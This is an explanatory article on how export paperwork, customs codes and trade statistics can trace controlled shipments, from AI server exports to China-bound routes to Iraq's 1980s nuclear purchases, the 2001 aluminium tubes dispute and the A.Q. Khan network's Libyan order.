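# Tracing nuclear procurement networks and AI chip shipments through trade records

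## What records does a controlled shipment leave, and who can read them?

Export controls are laws that require firms to get their government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. For decades they mainly covered arms, nuclear equipment and other goods useful for weapons. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. Enforcement relies largely on paperwork. A firm that ships a controlled good produces or collects an order, an invoice, a licence, customs declarations, transport documents and proof of payment, which together make up the shipment's trade trail. Such trails helped inspectors and intelligence services reconstruct the secret nuclear purchases made by Iraq, Iran and the smuggling network around the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Investigators now use the same kinds of records to look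 for smuggled AI chips.

Most of the goods are dual-use items, with both civilian and military uses, so a total ban would stop much harmless trade. Governments instead restrict the goods on a control list, which defines each one by its technical specification, and grant export licences for a named recipient and a stated use. The person or organisation that finally uses the good is the end user. A buyer who expects a refusal can order through a front company, which buys in its own name so that neither the seller nor the licensing office learns who the end user is. Transshipment, in which cargo passes through an intermediate port or country, is common in world trade, but it gives a dishonest buyer a place to change the paperwork and the destination. Diversion occurs when a good ends up with a user, or in a country, other than the declared one.

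### Two goods and two ways of classifying them

A frequency changer raises the frequency of mains current so that an electric motor can spin faster. Machine-tool builders use them, and so do uranium enrichment plants, because gas centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium, need a steady high-frequency supply. A weapons programme needs thousands of centrifuges. The computing counterpart below is an AI server, a computer that holds several (often eight) accelerators, chips made for AI computation such as Nvidia's H100.

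The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of governments whose industries export nuclear goods, publishes two lists. Part 1 covers nuclear material, reactors and equipment specially designed for nuclear work, including centrifuges and their parts. Selling these items normally requires international inspection in the receiving country. Part 2 covers dual-use items such as precision machine tools, high-strength metals and industrial frequency changers. Member governments write the lists into their own law and issue the licenses themselves. The US Commerce Control List is much wider. Its ten categories run from nuclear materials through electronics and computers to aerospace, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

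Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A225 covers frequency changers with a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 percent. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain chips above a set level of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the export control list, set the main TPP limit at 4,800 in October 2023, and Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800.

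Customs authorities classify the same goods under the Harmonized System (HS), which groups them by kind. The first six digits of an HS code are common to all countries. The frequency changer falls under 8504.40, static converters, together with phone chargers and laptop power supplies. An AI server usually falls under 8471.50, processing units for data-processing machines, as does an ordinary web server. Neither code depends on frequency or TPP. Countries add digits that divide goods more finely (American exporters report ten in total), but these don't follow the control list's thresholds either.

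Godsey and Lincy (2017) point out in *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* that when a record gives only the HS code, an analyst often cannot tell a controlled item from an uncontrolled one. A fuller description of the cargo would show which it is, but the exporter writes that description and can keep it vague to hide a controlled item. A few codes closely match controlled goods. HS 8401.20 is reserved for isotope-separation machinery and its parts, so a smuggled centrifuge rotor would stand out there if the exporter declared it honestly. Godsey and Lincy also report that a University of Munich research group on biological arms control once proposed giving more dual-use biological goods their own codes, which would let outsiders map the trade without access to licences.

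### From order to delivery

Suppose an American manufacturer sells the frequency changer to an equipment dealer in Dubai, an American supplier sells the AI server to a cloud company there, and both sales need a licence.

The **purchase order** names the buyer, the model and the price, and the **invoice** repeats them. The buyer and seller hold both documents, and outsiders see them only through a leak, a court case or a cooperative seller. The US Foreign Trade Regulations (*Purpose and definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules) require all parties to an export to keep their documents for five years and to give officials orders, invoices, packing lists and correspondence on request. In practice, officials can enforce this far more reliably against an American seller than against a dealer in Dubai.

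An **end-user statement** is a written declaration by the buyer or end user of who will use the good, where and for what, usually with a promise not to resell or re-export it without permission. The exporter keeps the statement, and the licensing office may ask for it. The statement relies entirely on the signer's word. A front company can sign one, and the seller may be unable to tell it from a real factory. Godsey and Lincy describe a front of this sort found in 2009 by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a private research group. China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, a Chinese state exporter, continued to make dozens of sales to American customers while under a US import ban, using a subordinate company that nobody had yet connected with it.

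**Licence application.** The exporter tells the licensing office the names of the parties, the ECCN, the value and the stated end use. Officials can check some of this because the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, part of the Export Controls Act of 2018, lets them inspect a recipient before granting a licence and verify the goods after delivery. The public can see almost none of it. In 1999 the Wisconsin Project asked the Commerce Department for records of licence applications since 1995 for dual-use exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, including each end user and statement of end use. The department released only totals by country. The group sued and lost, with one judge dissenting, in the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003). The 2018 act still keeps applications and licences confidential unless the Secretary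 of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, may request them.

**Export declaration.** Before an aircraft or ship leaves with licensed goods, the exporter or its agent files an electronic declaration. By the eCFR text of August 2026 it has 28 mandatory items, among them the exporter, the recipient abroad, the country of ultimate destination, the commodity code, a description, the quantity and the value. Licensed goods also need the licence number. Two features of this form matter a great deal for tracing:

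- The exporter gives the recipient and the destination only "as known" at the time of export. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know the end user, the reseller properly goes down as the "ultimate consignee". The declaration for a server that later disappears may therefore be entirely truthful. The rules ask for special care with eight places through which American goods often pass on to somewhere else: Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and Singapore.
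- The form has no field for the serial numbers of goods, except for used vehicles. A second-hand car leaves the United States with its identification number on file, and a far more expensive AI server does not.

Federal agencies may use these declarations to detect and prosecute violations. For everybody else they are confidential under the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, and an exporter may not give the filing to private persons, state governments or foreign governments. According to *Export information may not be disclosed to foreign entities*, a note by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Census Bureau saw a rise in foreign governments' requests for this information and answered that exporters could supply the filing's transaction number but not its contents. Customs officers in Dubai therefore cannot simply ask the importer for the American declaration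 and compare it with the import papers.

The carrier issues a contract of transport on the shipper's instructions, called a **bill of lading** for sea freight and an **air waybill** for air freight. The carrier can weigh the crate and count the packages, but it relies on the shipper to say what is inside. Carriers also compile a manifest, a list of all cargo on board, which gives outsiders their best view of American trade. Under the eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, US customs sells a daily file with 22 data fields on each shipment, including shipper, consignee, description, weight and container number. An importer can have the names withheld for two years at a time without showing that publication would do harm.

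Outsiders can learn much more about U.S. imports than about exports. For cargo leaving by sea, the press may copy the shipper's name, the general character of the goods and the destination, but not the consignee's name. If the frequency changer goes by sea, an outsider might therefore learn who shipped something to Dubai. Air shipments are even harder to trace. The U.S. Code allows disclosure of names on aircraft manifests as well as ship manifests, but *Maintaining vessel manifest confidentiality*, from the freight company C.H. Robinson, explains that the advance electronic data carriers file for air, truck and rail cargo are generally exempt from disclosure. An outsider is therefore unlikely to learn even the shipper's name if the server goes by air, as costly electronics often do.

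**Import declaration.** When the goods arrive, the importer declares their HS code, value and country of origin to the receiving country's customs service. Customs officers can open the crate but usually do not. Whether outsiders can see the declaration depends on the country. Cargo that only changes planes in Dubai may never enter the customs territory, in which case there is no ordinary import declaration there.

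The buyer's and seller's banks keep records of the payment, which an investigator normally needs legal powers or a bank's cooperation to get. If the buyer uses a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents certain documents, the file also contains copies of the invoice and the transport document. A plain transfer leaves little more than names, account numbers and an amount. Payment records can still expose a front company by showing who funded it, but the buyer can hide the source by routing the money through another firm.

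### Single shipments and monthly totals

Outsiders can buy or download two kinds of trade data. Transaction records describe single shipments and often name the seller, the buyer and the goods. Aggregate trade statistics give the value or quantity traded under an HS code between two countries in a month or year, and do not name companies. *World Trade Data* (2010), a survey prepared for the European Commission's support to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the statistics cover the whole world and are often free, while transaction records typically come from private companies and cover one or a few countries.

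Many governments publish only totals because a single record can reveal a firm's customers, suppliers and sometimes its prices. The American manifest rule treats the names of foreign consignees as commercial information for that reason. A statistics office can serve economists and trade negotiators without naming anyone. Some governments also withhold detailed totals. HM Revenue & Customs' *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries* (2023) explains that a trader in Britain can ask to have them suppressed, which helps protect a firm that accounts for most of the trade under a code.

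Transaction records have large geographical gaps. Godsey and Lincy compared four commercial services in 2017 and found that the countries with shipment-level coverage were mostly in the Americas, along with India, Russia, China and a few others. Of the eight transshipment places in the US export rules, only Mexico and Panama had shipment-level coverage from any of the four services. Some records also named only one party. A record of a sale from China to Iran would name the Chinese company but give only the recipient's country, while a record of a sale from Peru to Ecuador would name both parties. Prices ranged from about $100 a month for ten searches a day of recent US imports to $25,000 for a bulk file of six months of US data, but Pakistan put its import manifests online for free, with the names of sender and recipient.

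### Comparing two countries' figures

Totals can still give a hint, because most trade enters the statistics twice, as one country's reported exports and as its partner's reported imports. An analyst subtracts the imports from the exports. If American statistics show servers going to the Emirates and Emirati statistics show no such arrival, the goods may have gone elsewhere. The University of Southampton's *"Orphan Imports" and "Missing Exports"* (2024) uses "missing exports" for this pattern and "orphan imports" for arrivals that no partner reported sending. One cause is rerouting, since the destination reported at export is not binding.

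Honest trade routinely produces gaps between two countries' records, some of them very large. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide for official statisticians, uses Canada's trade with China in 2016 as its worked example. Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. Indirect routes can explain most of the $21.3 billion gap, because $20.6 billion of Canada's imports from China arrived through third countries, four-fifths of it through the United States. Chinese exporters could easily have reported the goods that went through the United States as bound for that country, while Canada followed international guidance and counted them by country of origin.

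Re-exports, goods that a country imports and sends abroad again without significant processing, cause the same problem. The OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) puts the gap between American and Mexican figures for semiconductors sold from the United States to Mexico at about $10.2 billion in 2024. The chips were made elsewhere and re-exported from the United States, but Mexico attributed them to the countries that made them. About 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports are re-exports, yet only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of theirs. Transshipped cargo does not appear in the statistics of the country it passes through, so those statistics can't show whether it was diverted there or transited legally.

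The remaining innocent causes are mostly smaller or easier to correct:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values do not. This accounts for around 5 percent of trade on average, according to the OECD's *Balanced trade statistics*.
- Goods leave in one month or year and arrive in the next, or sit in a customs warehouse. In the Canadian example time lags came to about half a percent of imports.
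- Exporter and importer choose different HS codes for the same article. The total trade between the two countries stays the same, but a gap opens under each code, which is exactly where somebody looking for servers would search.
- The invoice and the goods take different routes. HM Revenue & Customs gives the case of a French firm that orders from a British one and receives the goods straight from Germany, then wrongly declares Britain as the source.

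A front company can also use that last arrangement, with the paperwork in one country and the cargo in another. The totals contain no names, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The size of the gaps is another difficulty. Assuming a server with eight accelerators costs $300,000, a gap as large as the one in US–Mexican semiconductor trade would equal the value of 34,000 servers.

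## What did Iraq's purchases reveal, and how were they misread?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and by the middle of the decade Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment. It bought much of the equipment from Western firms, and officials often licensed the exports because they accepted false claims that the goods were for civilian use. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when they rejected Iraq's explanation for a shipment of aluminium tubes. Later investigations found that the explanation was probably true.

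### Licensed sales in the 1980s

Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization worked through front companies, embassies and the intelligence services. *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* (Boureston and Russell, 2009) describes how the commercial attaché in Bonn, Ali Abdul Muttalib, found willing German suppliers and learned to describe equipment in ways that would get licences approved. One supplier, a small firm called H+H Metalform, agreed to sell Iraq nine flow-forming machines, which shape metal into tubes, for $1–2 million each. When banks refused H+H credit to build them, an Iraqi front company took a 50 percent stake in the firm.

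H+H supplied about $25 million of machine tools and equipment for rockets and missiles between 1987 and 1990, and the German export office nearly always issued permits. The firm had declared that the machines would make gas cylinders, hydraulic cylinders and lamp-posts. Flow-forming machines can make gas cylinders as well as missile casings and centrifuge rotors, so an official who compared the declaration with the machine's specification would have found nothing wrong.

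A finished centrifuge rotor is much harder to pass off as something else. Karl Heinz Schaab, an engineer who had worked for a supplier to the European enrichment consortium Urenco, made carbon-fibre rotors and sent them to Iraq through an Austrian firm. According to Boureston and Russell, he shipped a few samples in 1989 and twenty complete rotors in 1990, and sold the Iraqis classified centrifuge drawings for $40,000.

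American export rules allowed most dual-use sales to Iraq. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 1994 that US policy barred nearly all defence sales to Iraq, but that no national security controls limited dual-use sales and few foreign policy controls applied before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Commerce Department approved $1.5 billion of dual-use exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990.

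In March 1991, after the Gulf War, the Commerce Department released a list of its export licences for Iraq. The list gave the equipment, date, value, Iraqi buyer and claimed end use, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* (1991). The buyers on the 771 licences included organisations that US intelligence officials knew were working on nuclear weapons and missiles, according to *Study: Commerce Dept. aided Iraqi arms buildup*, a press report on the group's findings. Commerce approved some of the sales without consulting the Defense, State or Energy Departments, although federal rules required it to, so its licensing officers could have missed warnings those departments held.

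Sales also continued when officials suspected a weapons purpose. According to a newspaper investigation quoted in SourceWatch's *Arms-to-Iraq affair*, American officials suspected by the autumn of 1989 that Iraq wanted a $14 million carbide plant for weapons work. They blocked one key machine but did not withhold licences for other components. After the war, UN inspectors found that the plant belonged to Iraq's main nuclear weapons complex.

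These weaknesses went beyond Iraq. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) counted more than 1,500 American licences for dual-use exports, mainly high-speed computers, to eight countries with suspected nuclear weapons programmes. Commerce had approved some sensitive applications without Energy Department review. GAO also criticised how officials selected and carried out checks on buyers before licensing and on deliveries afterwards.

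A licence also does not prove that anything was shipped. The New York Times reported in 1991 that only $500 million of the $1.5 billion in approved goods had gone to Iraq. The value of the licences overstates the total trade, but perhaps not the trade in the goods that mattered most. In *Iraq's Bomb, Chip by Chip*, Milhollin and Edensword (1992) picked out the licensed items useful for atomic bombs or long-range missiles and wrote that Iraq had received virtually all of them.

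In Britain the argument centred on Matrix Churchill, a Coventry machine-tool maker that the Iraqi government had bought. Britain had guidelines restricting defence-related exports to Iraq. According to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, junior ministers agreed between August 1988 and July 1990 to interpret them more liberally, which let through machine tools that Britain had previously barred. They told neither Parliament nor Customs & Excise. Matrix Churchill stated civilian uses in its applications and received export licences, including for a contract to help make parts of multiple-rocket launchers.

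West German authorities warned Britain in March and May 1990 that Iraq was diverting the firm's machines to military use. Customs investigated, and in 1991 prosecutors charged three executives with deceiving the government. The executives answered that the government had known all along. One of their reasons, according to the BBC as quoted in SourceWatch's *Scott Report*, was that Paul Henderson, the managing director, had been passing information about Iraq to British intelligence. Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* recounts that the trial collapsed after Alan Clark, a former minister, admitted he had known the machines could be used to make shells.

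The judge Sir Richard Scott then led a public inquiry, which reported in 1996. He concluded that William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister who had agreed to the licences, would have refused had he known what British intelligence knew about the machines' intended use. Scott also found that Britain had licensed no guns, ammunition or bombs for Iraq, which ministers quoted to the Commons (Hansard, 1996). That finding does not rule out a large British contribution to Iraq's arms industry, because it did not cover machine tools such as lathes, which can be used to make weapons. The trade minister Ian Lang was asked that month which machine tools exported under temporary licences had ended up in Iraqi weapons production, and he replied that he could not say with certainty (Hansard, 1996).

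### The capacitors at Heathrow

One sale failed because the seller recognised what the goods could do. CSI Technologies, a Californian firm, had for years sold Iraq capacitors, which store electrical charge, mainly for radar and radio transmitters. In 1988 Iraq sent an order with a new specification. The Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990) reports that the company's president, Jerold Kowalsky, thought the specification fitted only a nuclear detonator. His firm made such detonators for the American defence industry.

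Kowalsky's firm alerted US Customs in September 1988, and an 18-month sting followed, according to the Los Angeles Times. Euromac, an import company in England, paid $10,000 for 100 capacitors, and CSI sent the first 40 to Heathrow in March 1990. Officers replaced them with dummies and arrested the suspects on 28 March. American agents came across Al Qaqaa, an Iraqi establishment, during their inquiries and identified it as a centre for work on missiles, rockets and explosives, the newspaper reported.

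Capacitors are also used in photocopiers and air conditioners, and Time's *The Big Sting* put the price of one at about $200, so a customs officer reading the invoice would have had little reason to stop the order. It took someone who built detonators to recognise the evidence in the technical specification.

The next day the Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told the Commons that customs had stopped "the illegal export of nuclear material to Iraq" (Hansard, 1990). The Christian Science Monitor's *Heathrow Seizure Sheds Light on Iraqi Nuclear Capacity* reported that experts now thought Iraq might be two years from a bomb. It also confused the capacitors with krytrons, the fast switches used alongside them. American agents said the Iraqis had also asked about krytrons, but a month later Waldegrave told the Commons that the government knew of no Iraqi attempt to obtain them in the United States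 (Hansard).

In June 1991 a British court sentenced Euromac's Ali Daghir to five years in prison. According to The Independent, his lawyers argued on appeal that UN inspectors had since found no sign of the capacitors in Iraq's nuclear programme. This was a defence argument, and the inspectors may have missed things. But Al Qaqaa also worked on conventional weapons, so a link to it could not show what the capacitors were for.

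### What inspectors found after 1991

In November 1990 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because analysts had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had pursued several enrichment methods and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after the Iraq war, describes their surprise in its *Case Study* (2005).

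The largest surprise was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium particles. The lighter atoms needed for a bomb follow a tighter curve and can be collected separately. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), part of the final report of the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, dates the start of a large EMIS plant at Tarmiya to late 1987. By early 1991 Iraq was commissioning equipment there and had produced micrograms of enriched uranium. Iraq hid the programme from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors that spring, and admitted to it only after they seized EMIS components in June and July.

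Foreign governments already knew about Iraq's centrifuge programme, probably in large part because it relied on German engineers, European designs and imported parts. People outside Iraq therefore knew about the work and held records of it. For EMIS, by contrast, Iraq set up a network of its own plants to make the equipment and prepare the uranium. An outsider watching trade would have seen Iraq buying machine tools and industrial materials, which it also needed for its factories and conventional arms.

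Purchase records gave an incomplete picture even of the centrifuges. Iraq told inspectors that it had done only limited research at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. The work was in fact at Rashdiya, which the wartime bombing had missed because nobody had identified the site. Inspectors received a fuller account only after Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and they obtained a large collection of documents and equipment. Iraq never gave them the complete set of drawings it had received from the German engineers.

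Supplier records were more useful once inspectors were inside Iraq, because inspectors could use them to decide what to look for. Milhollin and Edensword arranged the American licences by Iraqi buyer, and in April 1992 they wrote that UN inspectors were still trying to find most of the items. A licence identifies a machine by its description and value, so an inspector also needs the serial number and the manufacturer's sales records to match a lathe on a factory floor to a particular sale. UN inspectors also tagged equipment themselves, and the Iraq Survey Group still listed tagged items at Tuwaitha in 2003.

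Uranium was easier to check against records because it can be weighed. Between 1979 and 1982 Iraq bought about 486 tons of yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium ore, from Portugal and Niger, and uranium dioxide from Italy and Brazil. The Iraq Survey Group could list these purchases by seller, date, form and quantity. Iraq did not declare the Brazilian purchase or one of those from Niger to the IAEA at the time. In June 2004 a joint team from the IAEA and the American-led coalition checked the stocks and accounted for all the uranium Iraq was known to hold.

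### The aluminium tubes

American intelligence learned in early 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The order was for 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a New York Times investigation that cites the Senate Intelligence Committee. Albright (2003) wrote in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* that Iraq sought more than 100,000 in all. The tubes had an outer diameter of 81 millimetres, an inner diameter of 74.4 millimetres and walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Authorities in the Middle East seized a shipment in June 2001, and American analysts obtained samples.

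An Iraqi agent tried to get the tubes released by saying that they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon, according to an account that National Review reproduced, apparently from the memoir of former CIA director George Tenet. The lie revealed little about the tubes' real purpose. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any use, so a buyer for a rocket factory had as much reason to lie as a buyer for an enrichment plant. The seizure proved that Iraq had bought the tubes and tried to evade sanctions, but not what it wanted them for, which analysts had to infer from the tubes' design and from what they knew of Iraq.

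The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, which need a strong, light material. They argued that the alloy, dimensions, cost and tight tolerances far exceeded what a rocket would need. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported them by calling rocket use "highly unlikely". The CIA also compared the tubes with the old Beams and Zippe centrifuge designs, reasoning that Iraq would choose a design it could build without foreign help even if better ones existed. Iraq was also shopping for magnets and balancing machines then, which a centrifuge plant would need.

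The Energy Department (DOE), which employs the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket 81 millimetres in diameter. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed. DOE's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note of 13 September, pointed out that IAEA inspectors had seen 66,437 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions at the rocket factory in 1996. Reports about the new order mentioned pressure tests, which are normal for rocket casings, whereas a manufacturer of centrifuge rotors would be expected to run spin tests. The tubes also had an anodised coating, which protects rocket parts but is unnecessary in a centrifuge and might even cause problems there.

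All the agencies agreed that a centrifuge could be built from the tubes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the CIA had consulted, found that it would be a poor one. The prototype Iraq built before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment as one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the inferior machines to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 of them. DOE noted that no country developing a bomb in secret had ever run so many. The tubes' walls were also thicker than 2.8 millimetres, the most that the CIA argued Zippe's published design allowed.

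The WMD Commission later went through the evidence that the CIA and DIA had relied on and found most of it weak:

| Evidence | How the CIA and DIA read it | What weakened that reading |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Suggested nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared using it in the Nasser 81 in 1996 |
| Tight tolerances | Too costly and demanding for a rocket | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuge specifications; inexperienced engineers often over-specify when they copy a foreign design |
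| A price of up to $17.50 a tube | A high price, which showed the purchase was a priority | An American manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27, without the tight tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | The tubes matched those already used in Iraqi rockets |

Some of this information was easy to obtain. The Ground Intelligence Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although DOE had published them in August 2001. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications for comparison, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. The Commission traced much of this to 1991. Analysts who had missed a hidden programme once did not want to be fooled again, and they took Iraq's denials as further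 evidence of deception, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

In October 2002 the agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Most called the tubes "compelling evidence" of this. DOE agreed that the programme had restarted but based its view on other evidence. Only the State Department's bureau dissented from the main conclusion. British intelligence thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but said it had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme.

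UN inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn. After the IAEA's first findings in January 2003 suggested that the tubes were for rockets, the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that the case was still open, according to The Washington Post's *US Claim on Iraqi Nuclear Program Is Called Into Question* (2003). In March, about two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. According to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that the information available before the war had pointed to a conventional rocket programme, and that the CIA was wrong to say the tubes matched the 1950s centrifuge design.

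The Iraq Survey Group could question the engineers and read the factory's drawings. It found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre rotor and concluded that rocket production best explained the tubes. According to its witnesses, the rockets were inaccurate, and in 2000 a 17-member committee tried to improve them by making the parts more uniform. Drawings from 1997 allowed a tube's weight to vary by 150 grams either way, and the committee reduced this to 30 grams. Iraq also had an ordinary reason to want coated tubes, because those it had bought from Germany in the 1980s for the same rocket had corroded while stored outdoors.

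Some evidence still did not fit the rocket explanation well. Before 2000 Iraq had made the rocket with less precise tubes, and in late 2002 its engineers accepted cheaper handling and looser dimensions for tubes made in Iraq, even as its buyers kept looking for precise ones abroad. Someone had also asked a supplier about 84-millimetre tubes, which would not have fitted the rocket, although the Survey Group found no clear sign that the request came from Iraq. The group attributed most of the inconsistency to bureaucracy and fear. The head of the military industries, Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, demanded quick results, and engineers tightened specifications so that he would not blame them for rejected parts. If the group's witnesses told the truth, the tolerances that had alarmed the CIA came from internal pressures in Iraq's rocket programme, which invoices and customs declarations would not have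 recorded.

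## How was the A.Q. Khan network exposed?

Abdul Qadeer Khan built a network of suppliers in the 1970s to buy centrifuge equipment for Pakistan, and later used it to sell centrifuges to Iran, North Korea and Libya. On 4 October 2003 American and Italian officials took five containers of centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya, and four months later Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Evidence published since suggests that intelligence agencies with sources inside the network identified the shipment. Invoices, delivery notes and payment records later helped investigators establish who had made the parts and how they had been shipped.

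### From buying to selling

Khan, a metallurgist trained in Europe, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment consortium Urenco in May 1972. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Dutch intelligence began to monitor him soon afterwards because he was requesting technical information unrelated to his job. He still had sixteen days of unsupervised access to two German centrifuge designs in late 1974, when Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate them. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters (frequency changers) for centrifuge motors. By October the Dutch authorities were worried enough that Khan lost his enrichment work. He left for Pakistan in December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

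The warnings led to little action. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Laufer mentions no supplier that reported an order from Pakistan the way CSI Technologies reported Iraq's order for capacitors. Pakistan bought more and more from companies Khan knew, and in April 1978 it enriched uranium for the first time. The United States cut off aid a year later, after learning of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but it imposed no meaningful sanctions once the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Pakistan strategically important. Dubai was already part of the supply route. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) cites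 a 1980 report that Canadian equipment for Pakistan was passing through the city.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the faster P-2, which left him with old parts to sell. Western agencies completely missed the change, according to Laufer, because they believed he was working only for Pakistan. Purchase records would not necessarily have corrected that belief, since a larger enrichment plant in Pakistan would also have needed more parts.

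Outsiders had even less evidence when equipment left Pakistan. Lin points out in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that the export rules of 2000 automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence, although Khan had so little supervision that he apparently did not need the exemption. Pakistan's government maintains that he acted without its knowledge. Mishra finds this hard to believe, because the army guarded the nuclear sites and would most likely have moved the equipment. The trade was partly public, however. Laufer notes that in 1999 the government published an advertisement listing gas centrifuges among equipment for export.

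Iran was the first known customer. In 1987 Khan's associates met three Iranian officials in Dubai, and an offer from that year included a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's deputy, later told Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges from Dubai to Iran on an Iranian-owned merchant ship. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. If so, a search of bank transfers would not have found the payment.

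Khan's dealings with North Korea are harder to date. He went there at least 13 times, and investigators suspect that he exchanged centrifuge technology for help with missiles. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, denied any exchange but said in 2005 that Khan had supplied centrifuge designs and machines.

### The Libyan order

Libya turned Khan down in January 1984 because it lacked the necessary specialists. It went back to him in 1989 and received design documents and some components in January 1991. A UN embargo interrupted the deal the following year, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) gives this history and dates the next delivery to 1997, when Libya received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two P-2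 centrifuges. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. Each machine has around 100 parts, so the network had to find about a million parts.

Bikar Metal Asia in Singapore, a subsidiary of the German metal supplier Bikar Metalle, supplied the aluminium for many of them. It bought from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia and delivered preforms, partly machined tubes and rods ready for a computer-controlled machine tool to cut into their final shape. Some of the paperwork is public because the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a private American research group, obtained hundreds of Bikar documents in 2004. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a delivery note for a tube 2,300 millimetres long, with outer and inner diameters of 212 and 168 millimetres. Each such tube yielded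 two outer casings for P-2 centrifuges.

The Malaysian police reported that Bikar had supplied 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades 6061 and 6082, neither of them controlled. But in June 2002 Bikar also invoiced the network for 7075 aluminium tubes for use in P-1 rotors. Nuclear control lists cover such tubes, which are made of the same alloy that Iraq had tried to buy. ISIS adds that another Malaysian company made the rotors.

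That company was close to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which did most of the known machining in Malaysia. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam and belonged to Scomi, an oil-services group. In 2001 Tahir offered it a contract for what he described as oil and gas components. The police valued the work at 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives $13 million, probably by mistaking ringgit for dollars.

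Tahir sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, to set up the production. Tinner imported machine tools and took back each drawing when the workers had finished a part, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Staff also told the police that he deleted technical drawings from SCOPE's computers. When he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk from his computer.

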